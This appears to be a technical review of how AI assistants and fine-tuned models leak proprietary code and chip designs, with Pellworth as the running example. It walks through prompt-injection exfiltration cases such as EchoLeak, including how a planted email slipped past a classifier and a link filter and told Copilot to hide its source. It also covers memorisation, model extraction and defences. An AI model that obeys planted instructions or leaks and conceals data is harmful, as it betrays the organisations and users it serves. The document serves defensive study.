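An outsider can also attack through the search without ever using the assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can question it, but anyone can send an employee an email, which then becomes part of the material it searches. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability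 Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account of how the attack got past each obstacle:

1. The search had to find the email. The researchers wrote a long one with many sections, each presented as a guide to a common subject such as staff leave, and repeated their instructions in every section. Search software usually cuts a long email into passages, so different sections could match different questions.
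2. Microsoft used a classifier to detect planted instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
3. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it overlooked a less common way of writing them. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context window into the address of an image, which the browser would load automatically.
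4. The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source. Each image address in CamoLeak stood for one character, but a single address in EchoLeak could hold a string of text, so one answer could leak a few sentences from a specification.

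Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything or even open the email. The employee did, however, have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Only material in the context window at that moment could leak, such as files found by the same search or earlier messages in the chat. To steal the specification for a Pellworth chip, an attacker would therefore want the email to match questions about that chip, and could start by including product names that Pellworth has announced.

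Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind. Researchers demonstrated the theft in a test on the real product, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

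Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to exclude outside communications from some of Copilot's answers. Excluding them addresses the cause much more directly than blocking another kind of link, but Copilot then can't help with questions about what a customer wrote.

Two similar flaws came to light later in 2025. Noma Security, the firm behind GitLost, found one called GeminiJack in Google's Gemini Enterprise. The attacker shared a document, calendar event or email containing instructions to search the company's data for sensitive terms. An employee's routine search then triggered the theft, and the data again left through an image. This was potentially worse than EchoLeak because the attacker could choose what the assistant looked for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini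 Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how the product works with its search and indexing systems. The other flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature for users who had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data out came from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might have seen nothing unusual on its network.

Researchers working on defences have paid little attention to what gets into the document store. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 studies by the stage at which each attack or defence acts. Of the 64 studies mainly about attacks, 42 examined attacks that plant material before the search, usually to corrupt answers rather than steal documents. Only four of the 56 studies mainly about defences focused on protecting the store.

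### Check permission before the search

The system has to check permissions before the model reads anything, because no prompt can extract a restricted passage from the context window if it was never put there. Once the passage is there, the company relies on the model to keep it secret or on a filter to recognise it in the answer, even if the model has paraphrased or scrambled it.

IBM's assistant applies the check during the search. When the software adds a document to the index, it labels each passage with the group of people allowed to read it. When an employee asks a question, the software looks up the employee's group, searches only the passages that group may see, and builds the prompt from those passages alone. Shi and colleagues give restricted design guides as an example of what needs this protection, while everyone in the organisation may read the command references.

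For a licensee's question, Pellworth's assistant would search the public manuals but not the staff-only specifications. The company could instead have it search everything, take the ten closest passages, and delete the restricted ones before building the prompt. That would also keep the restricted text secret, but if eight of the ten passages were restricted, the assistant would have only two to answer from. A licensee who got several thin answers on one subject might also guess that Pellworth was working on something.

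Shi and colleagues did not report any attacks on their filter. The case for it is that ordinary search software applies the rule without involving the model. The weak point is the labelling. If Pellworth restricts a document after indexing it, someone has to update the label on each of its passages. If an engineer pastes part of a secret specification into a public manual, that text gets the manual's label.

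The filter also can't remove the risk that an assistant will reveal a document it is allowed to use. Pellworth might want to warn licensees about a fault that only an internal report describes. The safe solution is for an engineer to write a public note and add it to the index, which takes more work than letting the model read the report and relying on it to leave out confidential details.

Permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the confidential files. Stopping it requires either a rule based on where text came from, such as keeping outside email separate from internal documents, or labels like CaMeL's that restrict where information can go. Permission checks also cannot remove what a model learned in fine-tuning, so Shi and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only on non-sensitive data or keeping separate models for different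 groups.

### What is different about chips

RTL and specifications can leak in pieces, and one piece may be enough to help a rival. A rival can learn what a circuit connects to from a passage listing its inputs and outputs, and Knechtel and colleagues report that such details also make it easier to extract a memorised design from a fine-tuned model. A thief who wants working RTL, however, needs nearly all of it in the right order, and has to join passages that the software may have cut mid-statement.

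Layout files are much harder to steal through a chat answer. The GDSII layout format is binary, and the layout of a large chip can be many gigabytes. Such a file is normally useless for text search, and the model could not reproduce it in an answer. An agent with network access could still send the whole file without reading it.

Much of the material also belongs to someone else. A chip company may build other firms' circuit blocks into its design, and it needs the factory's process design kit (PDK), a confidential package of device models, design rules and cell libraries. Sending this material to an outside AI provider may break an agreement even if no attacker is involved. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes a university team whose commercial PDK was not allowed to leave the university's network, so it tested open models on its own servers instead of using a cloud service.

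Pellworth is exposed to the same problem through the manufacturers that license its designs. If a licensee indexes Pellworth's RTL for its own assistant, the secrecy of that RTL depends on the licensee's permission labels.

Some tasks don't require the model to see this material. In *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a program on the company's own machines runs the EDA tools and saves their output. It passes the model only selected results, such as the worst timing error, the number of broken design rules and short descriptions of faults. The model never receives the factory's libraries or the full reports. This works for adjusting a layout, where the model can judge a change from a few numbers. It would be much less useful for finding a mistake in RTL, because the model has to read the code.

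*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) finds no common standard for passing work between agents and tools, as each system it reviews has its own conventions. It leaves open whether a standard could limit each agent's access without exposing confidential designs or tool reports.

Design files from outside can also carry planted text. Simulation and synthesis tools ignore Verilog comments, so a licensed block could contain instructions for a model in its comments and still pass every functional test. A test program supplied with the block could print instructions into a log that an agent reads later. Zang and colleagues list malicious design-rule files and script injection into tools among the threats to chip-design agents.

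### Has anyone stolen a chip design this way in a test?

No published work appears to demonstrate prompt injection stealing design files from an EDA assistant. Knechtel and colleagues describe none in their May 2026 review. The closest test they discuss is *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 models requests for help with hardware attacks, disguised as routine engineering. On the harder set of requests, compliance ranged from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent. *HarmChip* measures whether a model will help a malicious user, but not whether it will leak its owner's files.

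The risk to chip designs is therefore an inference from software cases. The inference is strong for a chip company that keeps RTL in an ordinary repository and uses a general coding agent, because the GitHub attacks did not depend on what the private files contained. The same reasoning applies to specifications that a general office assistant like Copilot can read. The inference is weaker for a specialised EDA agent on a closed network, because planted text might reach the agent inside a licensed block, but the agent would have no obvious way to send a design out.

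## Can a model trained on private code or chip designs repeat them?

A model trained on private code or chip designs can repeat parts of them, and sometimes most of a circuit, to a user who knows roughly what to ask for. It is hard to tell how much of the output's resemblance to a private design comes from the training data, because a model that has never seen the design will often write something similar. At Pellworth, the risk comes from the Verilog assistant's fine-tuned weights, which document permission labels can't protect.

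### How training leaves copies behind

Each adjustment to the weights during training makes the next token in the training text slightly more likely. One adjustment is rarely enough for the model to memorize a passage, but if the same passage appears repeatedly, the adjustments accumulate until the model's most likely continuation is the original text, word for word.

*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) gave early evidence of this. It examined 20,000 outputs from each of two open models, CodeParrot and a smaller version of it. About 57 per cent of the larger model's outputs contained memorised text, as did 43 per cent of the smaller one's. Much of that text was licence notices, which appear at the top of many files and are not secret. The study shows how readily code models memorise, but it is weak evidence that they would reveal a private algorithm.

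Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, later studied what makes memorisation more likely. They fine-tuned six open code models on 25 GitHub repositories created after the models' release, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 snippets, and checked whether it produced the next 50. The models memorised frequent snippets more than rare ones and simple snippets more than complex ones. Larger models memorised more. Early in training, a model could memorise a snippet and then lose it, but the set of memorised snippets became stable after several passes over the data.

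*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same effects of size and repetition in language models generally. According to *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026), a model is also more likely to repeat training text when the prompt closely matches the original context.

A chip company's archive probably carries a higher than average risk of memorisation, because each new chip reuses so much of the last one. Fifteen years of Pellworth's designs might contain a dozen near copies of the same video decoder. The circuits that are reused for that long tend to be the ones that work best, so the assistant may have memorised the blocks a rival would most want.

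### What commercial models recite

Recent commercial models also memorise code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test on a benchmark built from real bug fixes in public Python projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to try to elicit the problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix when given a fragment of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash output a problem and its complete fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them in its prompts.

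Credentials can leak in the same way. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recovered memorised access keys from models they had fine-tuned themselves and a few from commercial models. They matched the keys from commercial models to public GitHub pages but did not test whether they still worked.

All the code in OpenAI's test was public, and people had copied and discussed much of it online. A circuit that exists only in Pellworth's repositories won't be in a commercial model unless someone has leaked it or a provider has trained on the company's data. Fine-tuning changes this because it can train the model on the same small private collection several times.

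### Copies that a text search misses

A working copy of a private algorithm is useful to a thief even if the variable names differ. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for functions that a model had reproduced in behaviour but not in wording.

The researchers used pairs of open models that differed mainly in whether they had trained on a particular set of code. Both models in a pair received a function's opening line and some of the code before it, then wrote the rest. A coding agent ran the original function and both completions on about ten inputs. A function counted as memorised if the completion from the model trained on that code gave the same results as the original at least 80 per cent of the time, the other model's completion did not, and the wording was too different for an ordinary text comparison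 to detect the match.

Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of functions met this test, depending on the model and the programming language. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The exposed model wrote a differently organised function with the same logic, while the unexposed one wrote something unrelated. For the largest model, comparing text missed 92 per cent of the functions that matched in behaviour. A company that audits its model by searching the output for its own code would therefore miss most leakage of this kind.

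These percentages are low, but a thief might need only one good function. At the same rates, a company with 10,000 functions worth protecting would have between 30 and 340 at risk. The true figure could be somewhat lower because the exposed models had also trained on more code overall. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some matches may reflect those models being better at programming.

Repetition mattered here too, even when the wording differed. In the Python tests, for each function the model reproduced only in behaviour, the training data contained on average 83 others that did much the same thing in different words, compared with 14 for other functions. Deleting exact duplicates before training would leave these similar functions in place. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing functions with similar meanings as well, but they didn't train a model to see how much that helps.

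### An experiment on 703 private circuits

*VeriLeaky* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of this risk for chips. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on a public set of Verilog examples mixed with 703 modules (self-contained blocks of Verilog) from their own university research projects. Several of those projects had led to manufactured chips, and about a third of the modules were cryptographic accelerators.

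The researchers tested 27 settings, combining one, two or three passes over the data with three sizes of weight adjustment and three levels of randomness in the output. Each private module came with an instruction that gave its name, its ports (the inputs and outputs) and a general description. In the leakage tests, the simulated user typed that exact instruction, and the researchers compared the model's Verilog with the original in two ways.

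Structural similarity compares how the code is written. Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' code, turns each module into a tree of its statements and expressions and looks for shared branches. Wang and colleagues counted a module as leaked if the score was at least 60 per cent. Formal equivalence compares what the circuits do. Formality, a commercial EDA tool from Synopsys, checks mathematically whether the corresponding ports and registers of two circuits behave identically.

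A very small circuit shows why the two measures can disagree. This one stores a single bit at each tick of the clock, taking it from `a` if `sel` is 1 and from `b` if `sel` is 0:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (sel) q <= a;
  else     q <= b;
```

Another engineer might write the same circuit as a logical expression:

```verilog
assign d = (sel & a) | (~sel & b);
always @(posedge clk)
  q <= d;
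```

Formality would find these equivalent, because `q` always ends up with the same value. Dolos would probably give them a low score, because only one contains an if statement. Swapping `a` and `b` in the first version keeps the tree's shape, so the structural score stays high, but the circuit now stores the wrong bit whenever `a` and `b` differ.

Across the 27 settings, the generated circuits were on average 32 per cent equivalent to the private ones, with results for individual settings ranging from 18 to about 46.5 per cent. On the structural measure, up to 38 per cent of modules passed the threshold.

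The 32 per cent is an average of partial matches, not the share of designs that leaked. A module with ten points of comparison, three of them matching, counts as 30 per cent. The same average could come from about a third of the modules leaking completely or from every module matching at about a third of its points, and these would be very different losses for the owner. Wang and colleagues show one close copy, a cryptographic multiplier that the model reproduced with much the same wording and function. Knechtel and colleagues, who also co-wrote that study, wrote in their 2026 review that such models can "flawlessly regenerate" cryptographic accelerators, which is a stronger claim than the study's averages support.

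The structural results fit the pattern expected from memorisation. With medium-sized adjustments and the least random output, the share of modules over the threshold rose from 27 per cent after one training pass to 33 after two and 38 after three. The equivalence results fit that pattern less well. Their maximum, 46.5 per cent, came from the lightest training, a single pass with the smallest adjustments, combined with the most random output. Wang and colleagues treat this figure as an outlier. Memorisation is unlikely to explain it, since this model had the least opportunity to memorise.

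### Would the model have written it anyway?

Many circuits have a standard solution, so two engineers working independently may write nearly the same adder. Wang and colleagues give no leakage figure for a model that never trained on the private designs, so readers cannot tell from the 32 per cent alone how much the private data contributed.

The paper's separate test of code quality also works as a second measure of leakage, because an output passed if it was at least 80 per cent equivalent to the private module. This test used less exact prompts, which were GPT-4o summaries that kept the module's name and ports but dropped most of the detail. The best model passed 15.6 per cent of the time with one attempt and 40.0 per cent with ten. Based on the gains that the paper reports, the same model would have scored about 10.8 and 28.8 per cent without training on the private designs. It could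 therefore produce a close functional match for more than a quarter of the modules in ten attempts without having seen them.

Averaged over all settings, the private data added only 1.4 points with one attempt and 5.4 points with ten. This is reassuring about leakage, but it also raises doubt that training on the designs was worth the risk.

*SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, includes a proper baseline but uses a different measure. For the same 703 modules, it measured what share of the original text appeared, in the right order, in the model's output. The overlap was 37.9 per cent for a model that had never trained on the modules and 45.1 per cent for one that had. About five-sixths of the overlap therefore occurred without any private training, which is less surprising given that all Verilog shares a small set of keywords.

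The seven-point increase might still matter a great deal, because it is an average. It could mean that the model copied about 12 per cent of the modules perfectly, some 80 circuits, and learned nothing about the rest. It could also mean that the private training slightly raised the similarity of every module, which would give the owner little to worry about. A company auditing its own model should therefore look at the closest matches one by one as well as the average.

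The results are a worst case because they assume that users have the exact training instruction. A stranger wouldn't have it, and in the quality tests the model did notably worse with descriptions written by people. Pellworth's licensees are in a better position than a stranger because they know a circuit's name and ports, which they need to connect it to their own, and the manual gives them a description.

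A chip company that fine-tunes a larger model, however, might find more leakage than Wang and colleagues did with Llama 3.1-8B, which is small. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters reproduced behaviour 20 to 70 per cent more often than one with 7 billion.

A thief also has to recognise a good answer. The researchers could identify copies because they held the originals, but a licensee with ten versions of a circuit would have to simulate each one to find out which worked. Stealing a whole chip this way would be very difficult. If a thief needed ten modules, and each had an independent 40 per cent chance of appearing within ten attempts, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. Even then, some might be only 80 per cent right. Single blocks are the more realistic target, and a good cryptographic accelerator is valuable on its own.

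### Locking the designs before training

One way to protect the designs is to alter them before training the model on them. Wang and colleagues did this with ASSURE, a logic-locking tool intended to protect RTL from dishonest factories. It replaces fixed numbers with values from a secret key, makes branches depend on bits of the key, and adds dummy operations that only the right key will bypass. A model that memorises the locked version should repeat a circuit that doesn't work without the key.

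The researchers repeated the training of two of their best models with the same settings but on locked designs, varying the strength of the locking and the kind of prompt. Average equivalence fell by 9.6 points for one model and 9.9 for the other. The benefit ranged from about 3 to 14 points, depending on the setup. The share of modules over the structural threshold fell by less, 6.9 points for one model and 2.3 for the other.

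Code quality fell by an average of 10.8 points for the best model and 6.8 for the other. Private data had raised the best model's scores by 4.8 to 11.3 points, depending on the number of attempts. Locking therefore seems to have removed roughly as much quality as the private designs had added. If so, the company would have gained little or nothing by including them.

The protection also had gaps. The software couldn't process between 132 and 170 of the modules, depending on the locking method, and these went into the training data unlocked. With some methods, the model sometimes left out the lock and wrote an ordinary circuit. But the reduction of about ten points could understate how well locking protects the owner, because the researchers compared the outputs with the locked designs, and some of the remaining matches may be circuits that are useless without the key.

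### Making the model forget

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen material from a model after training. The owner divides the data into a set to forget and a set to keep, then trains the model further so that it gets worse at predicting the first set and stays good at predicting the second. *SALAD* compared six methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the material to forget, and gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the rest. Preference optimisation (PO) teaches the model to favour other answers, while NPO and SimNPO push it away from the unwanted ones. RMU scrambles the model's internal response to the material to forget.

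The table shows results after three passes of unlearning. The benchmark scores come from a separate experiment in which the models had to forget published test problems instead of the private designs, so they are only a rough guide to how much forgetting the designs would reduce performance.

| Model | Text overlap with the private designs (%) | Score on a Verilog benchmark, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
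| Never trained on the material | 38 | 38 |
| Trained on it, before unlearning | 45 | 43 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.7 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 14 |
| PO | Under 2 | 23 |
| NPO | 15 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 0.8 | 32 |
| RMU | 7 | 35 |

A model that had never seen the designs would score an overlap of 38 per cent, so the best result is the one closest to that figure. A much lower score means that the model can no longer write normal Verilog for those requests, and a licensee who noticed might guess which circuits the company had tried to hide. NPO did very well by this standard when stopped after one pass, with an overlap of 36.2 per cent.

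Even successful unlearning has limited use for Pellworth. The company trained the assistant on its designs so that it would know them, and forgetting all of them would undo that. Unlearning is better suited to removing training data included by mistake, such as a customer's circuit that someone added without permission.

Fine-tuning may also bring back material that a model was trained to unlearn. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The fine-tuning overcame training not to recite text, which is different from unlearning, but the experiment shows that a model can still contain text it no longer produces. Pellworth shouldn't let licensees fine-tune an assistant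 that is supposed to have unlearned important material.

### Turning down the features that recall

Another approach leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is writing. In *CircuitGuard*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on about 2,000 public modules and treated about 300 of them as proprietary for the test. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find 275 features that responded differently to the "proprietary" designs than to designs the model had never seen. Their software turns these features down whenever the model generates code.

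Suppression cut similarity to the marked designs by up to 80 per cent, with a moderate loss of correctness. The original model wrote functionally correct code 24 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 42 per cent, and suppression lowered it to 36. The model therefore kept two-thirds of its gain from fine-tuning, a better balance between protection and correctness than logic locking achieved.

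However, the two results came from different settings. When the team turned the features down far enough to cut similarity by 80 per cent or more, code quality usually fell from an average of 7.4 out of 10 to about 6 or lower. For combinational logic (circuits without memory), quality stayed at 7.7 only when similarity was cut by 10 or 20 per cent. Routing circuits did much better, with an 80 per cent cut in similarity at a quality of 7.5.

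The team also devised its own similarity score, which combines wording, structure and other properties of the code. The score doesn't prove that two circuits behave differently, so a rewritten copy with the same function might count as a success. Because the designs were public, the original Llama could also have been trained on some of them before the experiment. Repeating the experiment on private modules and judging the results by formal equivalence would be much more convincing.

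### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a model's weights. During training, the software calculates the adjustment that each example would make by itself, caps its size, averages the adjustments and adds random noise. A number called epsilon measures the strength of the guarantee. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^epsilon, which is about 2.7 if epsilon is 1 and about 22,000 if epsilon is 10.

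Catal and colleagues tested this on their six code models. Memorisation fell sharply even with epsilon at 10, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The models memorised about 70 per cent less licence text and almost stopped memorising import statements, the lines that load other code. Memorisation of control flow, such as if statements and loops, fell by only about 20 per cent. The method therefore gives less protection to a company's algorithms, whose logic is in the control flow, than to licence notices, which are of no value to a rival.

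The researchers found no significant loss on two sets of coding problems, but with only six models, their statistical test could have detected a loss only if all six had got worse. They also worked with Python, so the effect on Verilog is unknown.

The guarantee covers each training snippet separately, so it is weaker for a company that reuses its designs. If the same block appears in twelve of Pellworth's chips, the limit for all twelve copies together is e^(12 × epsilon), or a factor of about 160,000 when epsilon is 1. Removing near copies before training would strengthen the guarantee and also reduce memorisation directly.

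### Keeping the model inside the company

*VeriLeaky* assumes a company that sells outsiders access to its model. Pellworth does this, but NVIDIA built ChipNeMo for its own engineers. If outsiders can't query a model, they can't extract anything from it. Restricting access to employees is therefore a stronger protection than any of the four methods above, and the only one that doesn't make the model worse.

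An engineer inside the company who is allowed to see only one project could still ask the model about another, which is why IBM's researchers suggested separate models for different groups. A prompt injection in a file could also make an internal agent write out a memorised circuit without opening the repository that holds it, so the company would have to control where the agent can send text, even if the agent had no access to the designs themselves. The weights need as much protection as the RTL. A copy of Llama 3.1-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and someone who stole a fine-tuned copy could query it without limit, with any filters or feature suppression turned off.

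Pellworth could keep its present assistant for staff and train a second one for licensees on manuals and example code. The small average gains in *VeriLeaky* suggest that licensees might lose little. However, that study measured how well a model could write the private modules, and licensees mostly need help connecting to them. Pellworth could test this by putting a year of licensees' questions to both assistants and having its engineers compare the answers.

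## Can repeated queries reconstruct a proprietary algorithm?

Repeated queries can reconstruct a simple algorithm exactly if the algorithm returns precise numbers, sometimes for a few cents. With a complicated algorithm, they usually produce a copy that matches the original on most ordinary inputs but may fail on rare ones. They do not recover the source code. Pellworth could keep its Verilog assistant away from outsiders, but its power-estimation service only earns money if customers can query it, so the company can't avoid this risk altogether.

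### Four things an attacker might recover

Queries can't recover the source code, which would give an attacker the most complete copy of the algorithm. Every correct sorting program, for example, returns the same list, so an attacker can't tell from a sorting service's answers which method it uses or what its programmers wrote in the comments. If Pellworth's secret were a faster way to reach an estimate that anyone could compute slowly, its answers would reveal very little. But the secret is how to make better estimates, and every answer gives an attacker an example of one.

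Queries can't recover the exact parameters, the numbers inside the algorithm, of many neural networks. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive. Doubling a neuron's weights and constant while halving the weights applied to its output leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats a functionally equivalent copy as the hardest realistic goal. Such a copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input, which is all a thief needs to run a competing service.

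The easiest prize is a copy that agrees with the original on most inputs. Researchers measure this agreement as fidelity, which is different from accuracy:

```
fidelity = P[copy(x) = original(x)]
accuracy = P[copy(x) = y]
```

Here P means probability, x is an input drawn from a chosen mix, and y is its correct answer. Suppose Pellworth's service only reported whether a circuit would exceed its power limit, and was right about 90 of 100 test circuits. A copy that repeated all 100 answers, including the ten mistakes, would have 100 per cent fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. A copy that corrected five of the mistakes and changed nothing else would score 95 per cent on both. A rival selling estimates would prefer the second copy. Someone studying a fraud detector in order to evade it would prefer the first, because they want to exploit the original's mistakes.

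Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small image classifier on its answers. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images, 67.1 per cent of images altered to cause errors, and 60.2 per cent of random images. If a service returns a figure in watts, the tester also has to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same.

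### Solving for a formula

The simplest target is a linear scoring rule, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Imagine that Pellworth's service worked like this, using three measurements of a circuit, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

```
power = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3
```

The attacker knows the form of the rule but not the four numbers b, w1, w2 and w3. Four queries are enough to find them if the service returns exact answers. The last two columns show what the attacker would see if the service returned less information.

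| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Exact answer (watts) | Rounded answer | "Is it above 5 watts?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2 | No |
| (1, 0, 0) | 5.6 | 6 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2.4 | 2 | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3.2 | 3 | No |

The first exact answer is b. Subtracting it from the others gives weights of 3.6, 0.4 and 1.2. A rule with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so recovering it takes d + 1 queries, provided no query repeats information the others give.

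When the service rounds its answers, the second input seems to have no effect. If the service accepted large values, the attacker could set x2 to 1,000, get an answer of 402, and learn that w2 is within 0.001 of 0.4. If it accepts only values from 0 to 1, the attacker can search for the point where the rounded answer changes, for instance from 2 to 3. Each query halves the range in which that point could lie, so ten queries locate it to about a thousandth. Two such searches along x1 give b and w1. One more search with x2 set to 1, and another with x3 set to 1, give the remaining weights. This takes about 40 queries instead of four.

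With yes-or-no answers, an attacker can find where the estimate crosses 5 watts in three searches, using about 30 queries in total. This takes fewer than 40 queries only because the attacker learns less: the answers reveal the boundary but not the estimated wattage on either side. If every weight were twice as large, and b were twice as far from 5, the answers would be identical. More generally, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation* that an answer chosen from K labels carries at most log2 K bits of information, so a yes or no gives at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 labels at most ten.

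The same arithmetic has worked on real machine-learning services. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked logistic regression, a popular method that converts a weighted sum like the one above into a probability. Reversing the conversion turns each answer back into a linear equation. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, for less than ten cents at Google's minimum price. When the service gave only yes-or-no answers, the attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many. An attacker willing to accept a copy that agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time needed 827.

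Rounding gave only limited protection. For similar models that choose among several categories, rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

Tramèr and colleagues also extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service. Extracting one took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. Amazon's software first sorted some of the input numbers into bins but didn't show users where the bins began and ended. The researchers found the edges by changing one input until the model's output jumped. Such hidden processing would matter at Pellworth too, because customers submit whole circuits and never see the measurements the service takes from those circuits.

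### Following the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a circuit has more than 5,000 registers. The outcome of each test determines the next one, until the input reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the result. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same result, so there are no equations to solve.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out the tests a decision tree uses to make predictions. The service they attacked, BigML, returned a confidence score with each prediction, and the two together often identified the single leaf, or endpoint, that an input had reached. Their attack starts from one input and changes one feature at a time, repeatedly halving the range of values to find the threshold at which the result switches to another leaf. It then repeats the search from each new leaf.

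BigML also accepted inputs with missing values. When the decision tree needed a missing value, BigML returned the prediction for that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore start with every value blank and reconstruct the tree from the top down. This reduced the queries needed from 1,722 to 1,150 for a tree with 26 leaves, and from about 101,000 to 30,000 for one with 318 leaves. The attack recovered both trees completely.

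The attack on decision trees works less well when many leaves give the same result. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct results, and the basic attack produced a copy that agreed with it on 92 per cent of test inputs. Sending queries with some input values left blank raised the agreement to 100 per cent. Rounding the confidence scores to three or four decimal places made more leaves look alike and severely weakened the attack on several other trees.

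A recovered decision tree is about as close to source code as an attacker can get through queries, because an engineer can read it. If Pellworth's estimator were a tree, its thresholds would show which features of a circuit the company considers important and at what size they start to matter.

### Exact recovery of neural networks

The neurons described above are known as ReLU neurons, for rectified linear unit, and they output zero when their total is negative. As an attacker changes the input steadily in one direction, the network's output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, and then the slope changes. Those bends reveal the weights. Take a network with a single neuron:

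```
output = 3 · max(0, 2·x1 + 4·x2 − 1)
```

The output is zero until the neuron turns on, then rises by 6 for each unit of x1 and 12 for each unit of x2, so the attacker can tell that x2 counts twice as much as x1. The attacker can't tell from the slopes whether the 6 came from 3 times 2 or from 6 times 1, but a copy works equally well either way.

Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one layer of such neurons. Their attack finds a bend for every neuron, compares the slopes on either side to work out which side is "on", and then solves for the output layer with linear equations. It copied networks of up to 50,000 parameters with no disagreement on 10,000 test images. A network with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed on two images. By contrast, copies trained on the original's answers never passed 93.7 per cent fidelity in the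 classifier test, even when they started from the same random numbers and saw the training examples in the same order as the original.

Deeper networks are much harder to reconstruct, because small errors in recovering the first layers spoil the measurements of later ones. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, recovered nearly all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons, where earlier attacks had barely got past the third layer. The copies were very precise on 73 per cent of the input space. The attack needs the network's raw scores, computed with 64-bit numbers.

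Attacks that use only the model's chosen label have also progressed, but they need an enormous number of queries. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the first complete attack of this kind on trained deep networks. The targets had four or six layers of 16 neurons and classified small images, and the copies agreed with the targets on more than 98 per cent of random inputs. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six, which at 1,000 queries a second would take two months and more than three years respectively.

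Deeper networks can be even harder to extract. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and that catching it switching off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. The paper proposed recovering the neuron's weights from the next layer instead. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up label-only extraction by several orders of magnitude by reducing the calculation needed to group the results, but an attacker would still have to collect billions of answers from the service.

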